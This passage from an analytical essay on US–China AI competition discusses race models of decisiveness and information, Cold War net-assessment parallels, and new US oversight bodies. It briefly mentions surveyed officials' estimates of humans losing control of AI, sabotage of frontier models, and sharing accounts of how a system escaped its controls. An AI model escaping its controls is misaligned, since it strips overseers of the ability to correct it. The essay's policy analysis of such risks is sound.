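In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues made the outcome depend partly on luck. A state whose performance is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where e is about 2.718. They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety does more to help a state win. Decisiveness (*m*) also determines whether public information is harmful. In the main example, with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below. In less decisive races, luck matters more, so two close rivals who know they are close gain little by cutting corners and become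 more careful. States that know only their own weakness still cut corners. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge, however decisive the race is.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Two states with fixed capabilities compete for one prize, both know how decisive the race is, and a disaster hurts both equally. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause a disaster too, each state got less of the benefit of its own caution, so both chose less safety and the risk rose. That version fits AI better, since a Chinese company that finishes second will still release its model.

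Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. The paper suggests that it is high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as most new AI models are. In 2023, it also warned against cutting corners because of hype about language models, citing a survey in which experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has made that survey less reassuring. But neither model describes the contest between the two countries well if they are not competing in a single race.

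The models also differ on whether a large lead is safe. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) argues that near-equal capabilities are hazardous when China will not cooperate, and that the United States should extend its lead as far as it can. The near tie in the first model supports this view. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that between very hostile rivals, the shared risk can fall if the laggard catches up. Trying for a much larger lead could therefore increase the danger if it also makes China more hostile.

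### Where the Cold War comparison fails

People who hoped accurate estimates would calm the Cold War could cite the missile gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues use it to illustrate the danger of secrecy, suggesting that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly showing how few missiles it had.

Events after 1961 count against that hope. By their figures, the United States had about 40 ICBMs and the Soviet Union 4 when Washington learned the truth. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. American leaders had already committed to a large force and had other reasons for wanting one, so an accurate estimate came too late to stop the build-up, though it may have prevented a bigger one.

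The Manhattan Project is a similar case. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose. Learning that a rival is far behind removes one reason to hurry, but by then the thousands of people working on a project may have other reasons to finish it.

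An estimate of a rival's AI also goes out of date much faster than an estimate of its missiles. The Soviet Union took years to build a missile force, but a Chinese company can release a much stronger model without any visible construction and copy part of an American one within months. By the time an annual assessment reached the secretary of defense, its central estimate might apply to the previous generation of models.

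Private companies build the AI models, so a government assessor may know less about its own side than Marshall did. Marshall could ask the military services for their figures, although they sometimes refused. An AI company may hide its best model from its American competitors because it fears them as much as the Chinese. An accurate estimate of China will not slow the race between American companies. In the first model, with an enmity of 1, a maximum capability of 2 and full public information, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. American companies may feel less enmity toward each other than toward China, but they still have reasons to hurry even when China is far behind.

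The most important difference from the Cold War is that an AI system may harm the country that builds it. Cold War estimators thought that overestimating a rival would only lead to more defenses than necessary, but with AI it can lead a government to accept an unsafe system. Planners therefore have less reason to favor high estimates as a precaution. Some insiders take the danger seriously. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey of officials on the risk that humans lose control of AI. The answers are opinions, but they come from people who know how governments handle dangerous technology.

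A better Cold War parallel is the Soviet biological weapons program, which released anthrax over the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American analysts who counted only Soviet weapons would have missed the danger the program posed to Soviet citizens. Analysts who measured only America's lead in AI would likewise miss any danger that American AI poses to Americans.

### Who could do the work

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment lost its old standing in 2025, and Congress has since given part of the job to a committee. In U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), lawmakers told the secretary of defense to set it up by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to run it. The law asks them to:

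- forecast the progress of advanced AI, including any path to AGI
- assess the technology, operations and doctrine of America's adversaries
- analyse how advanced AI would affect American forces and commanders
- propose safeguards, a strategy for adopting AI, and ways to counter enemy AI

This covers much of what a net assessor would need, including the American side. But the law doesn't require the committee to compare the two sides or study how they would affect each other. The members also include the deputy chiefs of the armed services and the under secretary who oversees weapons buying, so many of them have programs to defend. Eisenhower's Net Evaluation Subcommittee had the same weakness. Congress has also asked for both diagnosis and remedies, tasks that Marshall tried to keep apart.

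Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the committee existed or had met. The law gave it no staff or money of its own. It must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. A public report would be an improvement on Marshall's secret assessments, because outsiders could check its forecasts. But the committee must close at the end of 2027, so it will not be able to explain errors found after that.

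Congressional pressure could help, though it might also narrow the work. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) describes Senator Jim Banks asking the committee to identify influential people in Chinese AI, study China's security practices and consider how someone might sabotage frontier models. Banks noted that DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community. His questions are useful, but a committee that answered only those would produce a threat assessment rather than a net assessment.

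The Pentagon's main AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Office and led by a member of the committee, has become less open. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that its website lists only two of its leaders. The House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment that would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" among the Pentagon's AI activities to study what AGI would mean for national security. Giving that study to an office that also promotes AI would repeat the problem of asking a military service to judge its own weapons.

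A separate technology net assessment office would be more independent. In 2023 Senators Michael Bennet, Todd Young and Mark Warner proposed an Office of Global Competition Analysis to compare the United States with its rivals in AI and other technologies. Such an office would need legal access to what American companies know about their unreleased models, and staff to test Chinese models, as the evaluators at CAISI already do.

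The White House has closer ties to the companies. It created a Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord with six leading developers, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards, in which case the companies would be judging themselves. The force also has no authority in law, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), so a president could close it as easily as Hegseth closed Marshall's office.

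American assessors might also learn from talking to China. In September, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Washington had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. After the two presidents met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

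*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a more ambitious bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the prize for leading is large, the pact can work only for some sizes of gap between the two, so negotiators would need a good estimate of the gap before proposing one. China would also have to believe that the United States would keep sharing after China had given up the technology.

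The incident channel is a more realistic place to start, because in the models the risk comes from information about capabilities. If one side tells the other how a system escaped its controls, both can avoid the same accident without learning who is ahead. The two kinds of information are hard to separate completely, since a detailed account of an escape also shows what the system can do. Officials could begin with failures in older AI systems, which both sides already know how to build.
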